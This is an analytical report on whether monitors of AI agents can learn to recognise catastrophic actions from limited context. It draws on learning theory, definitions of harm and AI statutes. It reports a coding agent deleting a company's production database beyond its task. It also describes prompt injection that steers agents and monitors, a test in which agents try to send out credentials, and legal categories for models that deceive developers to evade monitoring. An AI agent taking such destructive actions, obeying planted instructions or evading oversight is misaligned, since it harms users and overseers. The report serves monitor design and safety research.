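# Is catastrophic behaviour a learnable concept for a monitor with limited context?

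## The question and a running example

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser, a mail account or the control interface of a cloud provider. A user sets a task. The model proposes an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next step. The transcript is the record of instructions, actions and results. Because the actions affect real systems, a mistake can wipe a disk or publish a password, so developers often use a monitor to watch the agent and judge whether its actions are dangerous. The monitor can be a person or an ordinary program, but here it will usually be another language model.

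An organisation can tolerate some mistakes, but others are catastrophic, meaning that even one is too many. A monitor that reliably recognised catastrophic mistakes would be very useful. Engineers usually build this kind of detector by training it on examples, as they do with spam filters. Most of the evidence that a message is spam is in its text, but the danger of an agent's action can depend on information the monitor may not have, such as whether a backup exists, what the user meant by a vague request, or what somebody does with the result a week later.

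A case from April 2026 shows how little an action can reveal about the harm it will do. The founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software mainly for car-rental firms, reported that a coding agent had deleted its entire production database, which live customers depended on. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and the agent had been doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and prints the command. It contains an access token (which the agent had found on the user's machine), the operation name volumeDelete, and an identifier that begins 3d2c42fb. Nothing in the command shows whether the volume, a unit of disk storage,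 holds a company's live records or leftover test data.

Nor does the command show whether anyone could reverse it. At the time, a deletion through this interface ran at once with no undo, while the same deletion from Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour grace period. (Railway has since given the interface the same delay.)

### The monitor's position

Some monitors check an agent's actions only after they happen. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes AI companies whose monitors read the transcripts of agents that staff use internally. The monitors flag suspicious activity for human reviewers to examine. This can uncover a pattern of sabotage, but it cannot restore a volume that an agent has already deleted.

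The harder position for a monitor is before the action executes, which is also the position that matters most for irreversible harm. The agent proposes a tool call, the software holds it, and the monitor must allow or block it. In the formal model of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the monitor computes a score at each decision point, and a score at or above a threshold ends the run before the action executes. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studies a gentler version for agents that probe clients' computer systems for security holes. A rejected call goes either back to the agent, which can propose something else, or to a human.

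The world state *s* is the set of facts about the environment, whether or not the transcript records them. It includes what the agent has done and now proposes to do, what each storage volume contains, who belongs to a mailing list and whether a backup exists. The visible context *x* is everything the monitor receives when it must judge. It is a function of the world state, *x* = *v*(*s*), but *v* loses information, so two different states *s* and *s*′ can produce the same *x*. The label *y* is 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. A monitor is a rule that takes *x* and returns "block" or "allow", and we want it to return "block" exactly when *y* = 1.

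Caldwell and colleagues also use a function of this kind, φ, which cuts the transcript down to what the judge will read. They vary it from a standing policy plus the proposed call up to the full transcript. But φ starts from the transcript, whereas *v* starts from the world, so even a complete transcript is only a partial view of what *v* starts from.

The problem hardly arises in research where the monitor is given the relevant state *s* itself, as in the formal model of *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026). That monitor suspends the tool call, computes the state that would follow, and applies a fixed rule that returns Allow or Block for that state. If *s* included every copy of every file, the monitor could determine what a deletion would leave behind and check whether any live data had lost their last copy. A monitor that gets *x* cannot run that check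 unless *x* happens to contain the relevant facts.

### Why the visible context is small

One reason to limit a monitor's context is money. If the monitor checks every action, its cost grows with the amount it reads each time. Caldwell and colleagues measured this for eight judge models. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 1,000 decisions cost $4.20 when it saw the standing policy, the user's request and the proposed call, and $17.64 when it saw the whole transcript up to that point. Their agents averaged 49 calls per run, so monitoring a run costs about 86 cents with full context and 21 cents with the shorter input. Paying 86 cents is tolerable when the agent is making a bank transfer, but harder to justify when it is tidying a folder.

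The agent also has to wait for the monitor's check. Partly for this reason, Anthropic built the permission check in its coding agent Claude Code in two stages, so that slower reasoning runs only on what a quick filter flags. Inspecting the environment takes even longer. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave a model read-only tools to do this after an agent had finished, though they do not propose it as a live monitor. On one set of desktop-computer tasks, an inspection took about 90 seconds on average with one model and 148 with another.

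Transcript length is another problem. *Classifier context rot* reports that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text), and that frontier models of early 2026 missed dangerous actions more often in long transcripts than in short ones. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially lengthened the transcripts of a bank-transfer task and found that beyond about 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. This is a weakness of the monitors and not a gap in *x*, which still contains the revealing line, but it gives developers a reason to shorten *x*.

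Privacy also limits a monitor's context. OpenAI promises some business customers not to keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), safety systems compatible with that promise have judged each interaction by itself, although some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. The same announcement previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content.

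Sometimes designers withhold text on purpose because an attacker may have written it. A web page can contain instructions aimed at the agent, and these can also manipulate a monitor that reads the page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that checks whether each action proposed by an agent in Google's browser serves the user's goal. This model receives only metadata about the action and none of the unfiltered web content. Parker accepts that it has less context as a result, but argues that it also has a simpler job, which is to approve or reject the action.

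All of these limits are choices that a developer with more money, more patience or a different privacy contract could relax. But reading more text won't reveal a fact that no log records. Setia and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which an agent sends the requested slides to the requested mailing group. The transcript reads as a routine internal email, but the group includes an outside address that can be found only by looking up the membership. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the general point that a judge that receives only text cannot read files, database records or live web content. If the evidence isn't in the text, the judge's verdict depends on its prior assumptions.

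### A thousand deletions

In this report's running example, an agent proposes a command to delete a storage bucket, which is a named container for files at a cloud provider. The monitor sees the command but not what the bucket contains or whether the contents exist anywhere else.

Suppose 1,000 such commands arrive, and they look identical to the monitor except for the bucket names, which are random strings, like Railway's volume identifier, and carry no information. Of these commands, 20 are catastrophic because they destroy the only copy of live data, and 980 are harmless because they remove only scratch files (temporary output that nobody will miss). In the notation above, there are 1,000 world states, one visible context *x*, and a label *y* that equals 1 in the 20 catastrophic states and 0 in the rest. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

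Judging a monitor on cases like these takes three quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of those dangerous cases that the monitor flags, so a monitor that flagged 15 of the 20 would have a recall of 75%. Some papers instead report the false-negative rate, which is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, so a monitor that flagged 98 scratch deletions out of the 980 harmless cases would have a false-positive rate of 10%.

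Now take the two simplest rules there are.

| Rule | Catastrophic deletions blocked | Harmless deletions blocked | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Always block | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 100% | 100% | 2% |

"Always allow" is correct 98% of the time but catches nothing, so accuracy is close to useless as a measure when danger is rare. "Always block" has perfect recall, but it also stops 49 wanted deletions for every catastrophe it prevents.

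The same thing happens with real data. Caldwell and colleagues gave their agents tasks designed to tempt them to overstep their limits, but only 7.7% of the 4,897 tool calls were violations. A judge that approved every call would have been correct about 92% of the time.

A base rate also depends on the pool of cases. The 2% here is the rate among bucket deletions that look like this one. The rate could be far lower among all the actions an agent takes in a day, most of which may be reading files and running tests, so we can't assume that a monitor's results on one pool will hold for another.

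### Three questions in one

Whether a monitor can learn the concept "catastrophic" involves at least three questions, and the answer to any one of them can be no even when the other two pose no problem.

The category is well defined if anyone who knew all the facts would assign the same *y*. The bucket example meets this condition because we stipulate that destroying the only copy of live data is catastrophic and removing scratch files isn't. Suppose instead that the bucket holds a week of sales analysis that the company could recompute for a few thousand dollars, and that one engineer calls deleting it catastrophic while another calls it an inconvenience. Even if a monitor had access to the contents and the cost of recomputing them, and had been trained on a million similar cases, there would be no agreed answer for it to learn.

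Experts have this difficulty too. Caldwell and colleagues had five professional penetration testers (people whose job is to break into systems with the owner's permission) label every call with the full transcript up to that point in view, and all five agreed on 88.1% of the calls. Some of the disagreement may be error, but probably not all of it. The PocketOS deletion is hard to label for a different reason. The database and its backups at first seemed beyond recovery, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the data was later recovered, apparently in full. Railway keeps its own off-site backups, regardless of what the customer has configured. Whether the agent's command was catastrophic depends on whether the word applies to what the agent did or to what the company finally lost.

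The visible context *x* determines the label *y* if no two world states share the same *x* but differ in *y*. The thousand deletions fail this test by construction, even though the category is clear and the monitor could have any number of labelled examples. Whether a case passes depends on what the monitor can see as well as on the label. If *x* included a line stating whether the bucket holds the last copy of live data, it would determine the label, with no change to the definition of "catastrophic".

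Can the monitor learn the category from the examples available? Suppose the company does mark its live buckets with a code buried in the name, and anyone who knows the code can sort all 1,000 commands correctly. The category is now clear and *x* determines it, but the people training the monitor don't know the code. They have 50 labelled commands drawn at random from the thousand. On average one of the 50 is catastrophic, and a little more than a third of the time none is, so the monitor has no examples from which to learn the code. Learning theory has a standard for how many examples are enough, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, but a shortage of examples is a practical problem well before anyone applies that standard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company tested Claude Code's permission check with 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its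 own staff and 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

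## Three meanings of "catastrophic": outcome, decision and risk

We stipulated the labels for the thousand deletions. In real cases, someone has to decide what "catastrophic" applies to, and people variously apply it to outcomes, decisions and risks.

"Catastrophic" can describe an outcome, a decision or a risk. A catastrophic outcome is a harm so grave that a single occurrence is unacceptable. A catastrophic decision is a choice that was unacceptable given what the agent could know, whatever followed. An action carries a catastrophic risk if *p* > τ, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophic outcome given a stated body of information, and τ is the highest probability that the people responsible will accept.

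These meanings often agree, but they can differ. Suppose an agent deletes a production bucket without looking inside, and the provider turns out to have kept copies that nobody at the company knew about. The company recovers the data, so the outcome isn't catastrophic, but the decision was as bad as it would have been without the copies.

Suppose a careful agent confirms that the owner wants the bucket gone, finds the backup, and restores a sample file to check that the backup works before deleting the bucket. But the rest of the backup is corrupt, and the company loses everything. The decision is hard to fault, and the risk looked tiny beforehand.

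In a third case, an agent upgrades a database in place without first saving a copy. Such upgrades ruin the data one time in a thousand. The outcome this time is fine, but a company that upgraded 1,000 databases this way would have a 63% chance of ruining at least one. Whether the decision was catastrophic depends on the alternatives. The gamble was indefensible if saving a copy would have cost a few cents, but it was the right choice if the database had a fault that would probably destroy it within the hour and only the upgrade could fix it.

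| Case | Catastrophic outcome? | Catastrophic decision? | Risk, on what the agent knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked deletion, unknown backup | No | Yes | High |
| Checked deletion, corrupt backup | Yes | No | Very low |
| One-in-a-thousand upgrade that works | No | Depends on the alternatives | 0.1%, too high if τ is lower |

The facts that determine these labels also become available at different times. When a monitor has to allow or block a call, the outcome hasn't happened yet, and it can remain unclear for a while afterwards. PocketOS's data, for example, looked lost but was later recovered. The facts needed to judge a decision all exist when the agent acts: its instructions, what it had read, the safer options it had, and what a quick check would have shown. Someone with the full transcript can often judge the decision immediately. A monitor that sees less than the agent did may not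 be able to, and no transcript contains the result of a check the agent never ran.

A risk estimate is also available beforehand, but later events can confirm it only across many similar actions, not for a single one. The estimate depends on what the person or system making it knows. Somebody at Railway who knew about the off-site backups could have estimated a lower risk of permanent loss than the agent could.

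Of the thousand deletions, 20 are catastrophic by outcome. If the agent saw only the random bucket names, as the monitor did, and checked nothing, then it made the same decision 1,000 times on the same information, so all 1,000 decisions get the same label. Each deletion also carries the same 2% risk, so all of them are above the risk limit or all are below it. A monitor could get all of these decision and risk labels right, but acting on them would mean allowing every deletion or blocking every deletion. If the agent had listed each bucket's contents earlier, in a part of the transcript that the monitor doesn't get, the decision labels would differ between commands that look identical to the monitor.

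### Christiano's definition and an objection

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a catastrophe by its outcome, as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

He proposed training on a different label. An oracle, which could be a human analyst, reads a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. It should mark the transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to handle them. He included the second condition because his training procedure relies on invented transcripts, which the oracle also judges. In an invented transcript, the command line might return random symbols for an hour before the agent deletes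 something important, and we don't need an agent that can handle that situation.

Christiano also assumed that at least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A reader of the proposal objected that this assumption fails if the oracle judges by outcomes alone. The argument has three premises:

1. The environment can do anything computable, so it can send the agent any sequence of observations, whatever the agent does.
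2. The oracle looks only at outcomes, as they appear in those observations.
3. There is at least one sequence of observations that the oracle would call catastrophic.

The first premise implies that some environment produces the sequence in the third premise whatever the agent does. The second implies that the oracle marks the resulting transcript as catastrophic. So every policy fails in that environment, including doing nothing. In the bucket example, the provider's data centre burns down in this environment, and an agent that refused to delete anything reads that the data are gone.

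The argument is valid, and the third premise is hard to give up, since without it nothing would count as a catastrophe. That leaves two ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to restrict what the environment can do, for example by assuming that data centres don't burn down and that backups that pass a test are sound. Engineers make such assumptions all the time, though in the checked deletion above one of them was false. The other is to have the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as the outcomes.

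Another reader replied that Christiano had already taken the second option, because his oracle sees actions and his first condition is about the decision. This reading of the proposal is correct, but the objector's answer also seems right. Such an oracle has to determine whether the agent's actions were *knowably* going to cause something bad, so the goal is now to avoid foreseeable catastrophes, which is weaker than never letting one happen. One argument for the weaker goal is that an agent held responsible for every catastrophe would have a reason to neglect its task and, for example, inspect the data centre's sprinklers instead.

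Judging decisions also takes a competent judge. Christiano expected a human judge to be enough for weak AI systems. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person, so he wanted its judge to be a team of humans and AI that is more capable than the system.

### Counting deaths and dollars

Lawmakers have mostly defined catastrophe by numerical thresholds. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

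The definition, as it stands in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law, combines a risk with an outcome. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

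- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York changed its threshold within months. Under the December 2025 version of its RAISE Act, "critical harm" began at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition, with its threshold of more than 50 people. It also doesn't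 count a fall in share value as property damage. An incident with 70 deaths and little property damage would meet the final threshold but not the December one.

A single company can use two thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet laws like California's, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or at hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The older framework's monetary threshold is therefore more than a hundred times higher. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the older one remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

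One difficulty for a monitor using such a count to label a single action is scale. None of the thousand deletions causes close to a billion dollars in damage, so none is catastrophic under California's definition, and a monitor that always answered "allow" would be right every time. But losing its only database could put a small company out of business, so such a company needs its own threshold.

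The statutes also use the wrong unit, because they count the damage from an incident, and one incident can take thousands of tool calls. If an agent breaks into a bank with 5,000 commands and causes $1.2 billion in damage, no single command accounts for the whole amount, and many may have been ordinary file listings. The law's phrase "materially contribute" ties a developer's conduct to the total, but it doesn't divide the total among commands. Not every large loss would qualify, either. Deleting $2 billion worth of data by honest mistake would seem to fit none of California's three kinds of conduct.

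These rules are meant to govern what developers assess, publish and report, not single calls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise sets out how the company makes decisions about developing and deploying models. A count can apply to a single action when combined with a probability. For example, a command with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected loss of $1 million, which a company can compare with the command's value. But the result is a risk label, and the statutes don't give a figure for how probable a "material" risk must be.

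The same laws also use labels that don't require harm. California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This fourth kind depends on conduct and risk, so the label can apply on the day of the deception.

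In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. The company acted because it could not rule out the danger, before anyone had shown that the danger was real.

### Labelling the attempt

People who build monitors need labels for thousands of transcripts and can rarely wait for outcomes. In *HazardAuditor*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran four kinds of agent in controlled environments, converted the logs into a common format, and trained a guard model to classify each run as safe or unsafe. They count a run as unsafe if and only if at least one tool call, or something the agent produced, is an unauthorised action toward the harmful objective in the test case.

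Their example is an agent that reads a planted instruction to send out a secret credential. If it refuses, the run is safe, even though the transcript contains malicious text. If it calls a tool to read or send the credential, the run is unsafe, whether or not the call succeeds. The environment's response is only corroborating evidence.

Under this rule, an unauthorised deletion is unsafe even if an unknown backup saves the data or the system refuses the command. The label therefore doesn't depend on luck, and a labeller can assign it as soon as the agent makes the call. The guard can learn it fairly well. On a test with 100 safe and 100 unsafe runs for each agent, its accuracy ranged from 86.5% to 95.5%. It beat the best earlier guard built for agents by 4 to 16.5 percentage points. In real use, far fewer than half of runs would be dangerous, so these figures don't directly predict everyday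 performance.

The rule also fails to capture "catastrophic" in two ways. It doesn't grade severity, so leaking a worthless test password counts the same as leaking the key to a bank's payment system. It also depends on authorisation, so if the owner tells the agent to delete a bucket and both have forgotten that it holds the only copy of the accounts, the run counts as safe. The label is learnable partly because it doesn't depend on the fact that made 20 of the thousand deletions catastrophic.

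What counts as unauthorised can depend in turn on what the user intended, a problem that content moderators know well.

### Harm compared with what?

An *action* is harmful if it made things worse than they would otherwise have been. Labelling an action by its outcome therefore takes more than waiting to see whether harm occurs, because nobody observes what would have happened without the action.

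In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) show the difference with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 (10% of all patients given it) would have lived without it.

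Their definition compares the outcome with what would have followed from a default action, such as giving no treatment. If *a* is the action taken, *o* the outcome observed, *ā* the default action and *U* how good an outcome is for the person affected, then in the simplest case the harm is

*h*(*a*, *o*) = Σ P(*o*\* would have followed *ā*, given *a* and *o*) × max{0, *U*(*o*\*) − *U*(*o*)},

where the sum runs over every outcome *o*\* that the default might have had. Count survival as 1 and death as 0. For a patient who died under treatment 2, the formula gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The death is certain, but whether the treatment harmed this patient is a coin toss.

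More data of the same kind wouldn't settle it. Suppose a trial shows that 50 in 100 patients survive untreated and that 20 in 100 die under treatment 2. All 20 might have survived untreated, or none of them might have. The trial's figures would be the same either way, because no patient is both treated and untreated. Choosing between these possibilities requires a causal model of how the treatment works. Logs of deletions and later losses have the same limitation. If an agent wipes a volume on a disk that was already failing, the log records the loss but not whether the data would soon have been lost anyway.

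Comparing outcomes with and without an action can mislead even when the causes are known. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a database at nine, and at noon a fire destroys the building that held it. By evening the company would have had no data either way, so the comparison shows no harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a case with the same structure, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him strikes his body. Their test of causation changes the action while holding certain other facts as they actually were. In the database example, the fire destroyed no data, since none were left. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the deletion, the database survives, so the deletion caused the loss. Richens and colleagues have a more general version of their own definition for such cases.

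Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of well-being. An action harms somebody if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative would have led to a better one. The default level has to be specified, and it can depend on custom. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than with one, but whether the customer harmed the waiter depends on whether tips are customary, as they are in the United States and often aren't in Europe. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same researchers, extends the definition to cover how much harm was done, which is needed to judge whether an outcome was catastrophic.

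The two groups disagree about a case similar to the checked deletion. A doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor took it, so there was no harm by Richens and colleagues' definition. Beckers and colleagues find this plainly wrong because the patient was harmed, even if the doctor was blameless. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. The choice matters for a monitor because using standard practice as the default makes harm depend more on the decision, while using a default level of well-being keeps it a judgement of the outcome.

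People can disagree even about which alternatives to consider. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its design allows a driver 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. The manufacturer compares hitting the fence with doing nothing. Bob compares it with a warning, which he says would have let him avoid both the fence and the stationary car. They can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the car could have done better. So a complete record of events may not settle an outcome label, because someone still has to supply a causal model, a default and a list of alternatives.

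### Borderline cases

Even if people settle all of that, "catastrophic" is still vague. If losing a week of records is tolerable and losing ten years of them isn't, there is no exact number of days at which the loss becomes intolerable. A law can set a line at 50 people, but the two New York thresholds and OpenAI's two definitions show how differently careful people can place it.

One reply, which is mostly right, is that clear cases suffice. Wiping a hospital's only patient records is clearly catastrophic, and deleting a scratch file clearly isn't. A monitor that sorted such cases correctly would be valuable even if it were erratic on the cases in between. A harm near the line is about as bad as the worst harm we would tolerate, so misclassifying it in either direction usually matters little. Disagreement among labellers limits how well anyone can measure a monitor, but it doesn't cast doubt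 on the clear cases.

The reply is weaker against an agent or attacker that looks for the threshold and stays just below it, for example by doing damage in many small steps. It also addresses only vagueness. If 30 of the 980 harmless deletions were borderline and we excluded them, 950 deletions of worthless scratch files and 20 of the only copy of live data would remain. Anyone who could look inside the buckets would label all 970 without hesitation, but the monitor would still see the same command each time.

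## What it means for a concept to be learnable

When the category is clear and the visible context determines the label, learning theory gives a precise answer to how many labelled examples a monitor needs and what it has learned once it has seen them. This answer goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), in which a machine has learned a concept if it has acquired a program for recognising that concept without anyone writing the program.

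The version that most people now use is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In the form that Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, gave it in 1989, it works like this:

1. Examples arrive independently at random from a fixed distribution *D*, which the learner doesn't know. For a monitor, each example is a visible context *x*.
2. A true rule *c* gives each example its correct label.
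3. The learner has a class *H* of candidate rules and picks a rule *h* from it on the basis of the labelled examples.
4. The error of *h* is the probability that *h* and *c* disagree about a fresh example from the same *D*.
5. The learner succeeds if this error is at most ε. It may fail with probability at most δ, since any random sample can be unrepresentative.

"Approximately" refers to the tolerance ε, and "probably" refers to δ. A class is learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, a single number of examples is enough whichever rule in the class is true and whatever *D* is.

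Suppose the company that marks its live buckets with a code ends every bucket name in a string of digits, and uses the same last six digits for all live buckets and no others. There are then a million candidate rules, from "catastrophic if the name ends in 000000" to "catastrophic if the name ends in 999999". One of them is the true rule, but the people training the monitor don't know which.

### How many examples are enough

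Take any rule whose error is greater than ε. The chance that it gives the right label to one random example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gives the right label to all *m* examples is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such bad rules, where |*H*| is the number of rules in the class. The chance that even one of them fits the whole sample is therefore at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*). If we make this no greater than δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule that fits the sample is a good one, and the learner can pick any of them. Solving for *m* gives

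*m* ≥ (1/ε) (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

For a million rules, an error of at most 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.05, this is 100 × (13.82 + 3.00), or about 1,680 examples.

Because *m* grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, even a class of a billion rules would need only about 2,370 examples. Greater accuracy increases *m* faster, since halving ε doubles it. With the 50 labelled commands from the earlier example, the formula guarantees only an error below about 34%, which is no use when the rule "always allow" has an error of 2%.

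The formula covers the worst case, and this problem is easier because a single dangerous example reveals the code. If 2% of examples are dangerous, about 150 random examples have a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Infinite classes, imperfect classes and slow searches

Counting rules doesn't work when a class has infinitely many, such as "block if the bucket holds between *a* and *b* gigabytes" for any numbers *a* and *b*. Learning theorists then use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The bucket rules can label a 1-gigabyte bucket and a 5-gigabyte bucket in all four ways, because a range can contain both, neither, or either one alone. With any three buckets, no rule can block the smallest and the largest without also blocking the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

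Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from some technical exceptions, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. If a rule could consist of any number of separate ranges, the class would have infinite VC dimension. It would then contain a rule to fit any set of labels, so a good fit to the sample would be no evidence about the buckets outside it.

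These results assume that the true rule is in *H*. Agnostic learning drops that assumption and only requires the learner to find a rule whose error is within ε of the lowest in the class. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) aimed to make this practical. Agnostic learning takes more data, since the standard bound grows with 1/ε² and comes to about 350,000 examples for the million rules above. The best rule in the class may also be bad. For the thousand identical deletions, the most accurate rule is "always allow", so an agnostic learner that returned it would meet this standard.

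Even with enough data, a learner may be unable to find a good rule with a feasible amount of computation. Valiant used cryptography to make this point. Suppose the company builds each bucket name by encrypting a random number together with a mark for "live" or "scratch", using a secret 128-bit key. Each possible key is a candidate rule, so there are 2^128 of them, and by the formula, about 9,200 examples are enough to identify a good one. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation will find it from those examples. Ciphers are an extreme case, but Kearns and colleagues gave strong evidence that agnostic learning is computationally intractable even for rules that just join simple conditions with "and".

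### Average error and missed catastrophes

The error in the PAC guarantee is an average over everything the monitor sees. If *p* is the base rate, then

error = *p* × (false-negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × (false-positive rate).

Suppose that one action in a million is catastrophic. A monitor that labels every action "not catastrophic" has an error of 0.000001, ten thousand times smaller than the tolerance of 0.01, so it satisfies the PAC standard while catching nothing. Kearns and Li remark in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can in effect ignore examples that are very unlikely to come up in training, because they contribute so little error. That is sensible for a spam filter, but here the unlikely examples are the catastrophes the monitor is meant to catch.

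To guarantee that the monitor misses at most a tenth of catastrophes, we have to set ε to a tenth of the base rate, or 0.0000001. By the same formula, this takes about 168 million random examples. On average, 168 of those would be catastrophes or attempts that somebody stopped in time.

Blumer and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed. For these values of ε and δ, no learning method can give the PAC guarantee with fewer than about 30 million. Suppose one case in ten million is of a kind that is dangerous under one candidate rule and harmless under another, and all the others are of a familiar harmless kind. A sample of fewer than about 30 million cases has more than a 5% chance of containing none of the rare kind, and the learner then has no way to choose between the two rules.

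### Sampling the dangerous cases separately

The obvious remedy is to sample catastrophes separately instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. In Kearns and Li's version of the model, the learner has one source of positive examples and another of negative ones, and must keep its error low on each. We can repeat the derivation using dangerous examples alone. A rule that misses more than a tenth of catastrophes has less than a 0.9^*m* chance of flagging all *m* dangerous examples, so ε is now 0.1 and the formula gives 168 examples. The random sample of 168 million contained the same number of catastrophes, and its other examples only helped to control false alarms.

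Keeping the false-positive rate below 0.1% takes about 16,800 harmless examples by the same formula (each of the two guarantees has its own 5% chance of failing). At a base rate of one in a million, that limit would still allow about a thousand false alarms for every catastrophe. But harmless examples are plentiful, so a developer can set a much tighter limit.

A related statistical method caps the rate of the more serious kind of error, then makes the other rate as low as possible. According to *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a widely applicable algorithm for this needs a minimum number of examples from the class whose error rate is capped, which is usually the scarcer one. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) also lets the classifier give no verdict, and caps both error rates among the cases it decides. That would suit a monitor that can pass hard cases to a person,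 although the caps don't cover those cases.

Separate sampling doesn't make more concepts learnable. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1988) showed in *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability* that the one-source and two-source models are equivalent for polynomial-time learning. With the limits above, separate sampling reduces the number of examples needed from 168 million to about 17,000, although a tighter limit on false alarms would raise the second figure.

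It also adds the assumption that the 168 dangerous examples are a random sample of the catastrophes the monitor will face. A random stream of real activity meets this condition as long as the future resembles the past, but an assembled collection may not. If all 168 are bucket deletions, the guarantee doesn't extend to leaked passwords. Since real catastrophes are scarce, most of the examples will probably be constructed, and their resemblance to real ones would have to be established separately.

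### A guarantee that covers every input

Valiant's original model was stricter in a way that looks attractive for a monitor. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) explains that it isn't the PAC model usually credited to his paper. Valiant's learner receives only positive examples, but it can also query an oracle about any input. The rule it produces must never wrongly answer "yes" on any input, though it may answer "no" to a small share of the true positives.

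If the concept is "harmless", a monitor that learned it in Valiant's sense would never approve a catastrophic action, however rare or strange, and would block only a few harmless ones. This is much closer to what we want than a low average error.

Fewer classes are learnable in this sense. Hanneke and colleagues give an example that closely fits this problem. Suppose there are infinitely many possible inputs, and either all of them are harmless or all but one are. The VC dimension of this class is 1, so PAC learning is easy. But after any finite number of questions to the oracle, the exception could still be any input the learner hasn't checked, so the learner can't safely approve any of those and would have to block nearly everything.

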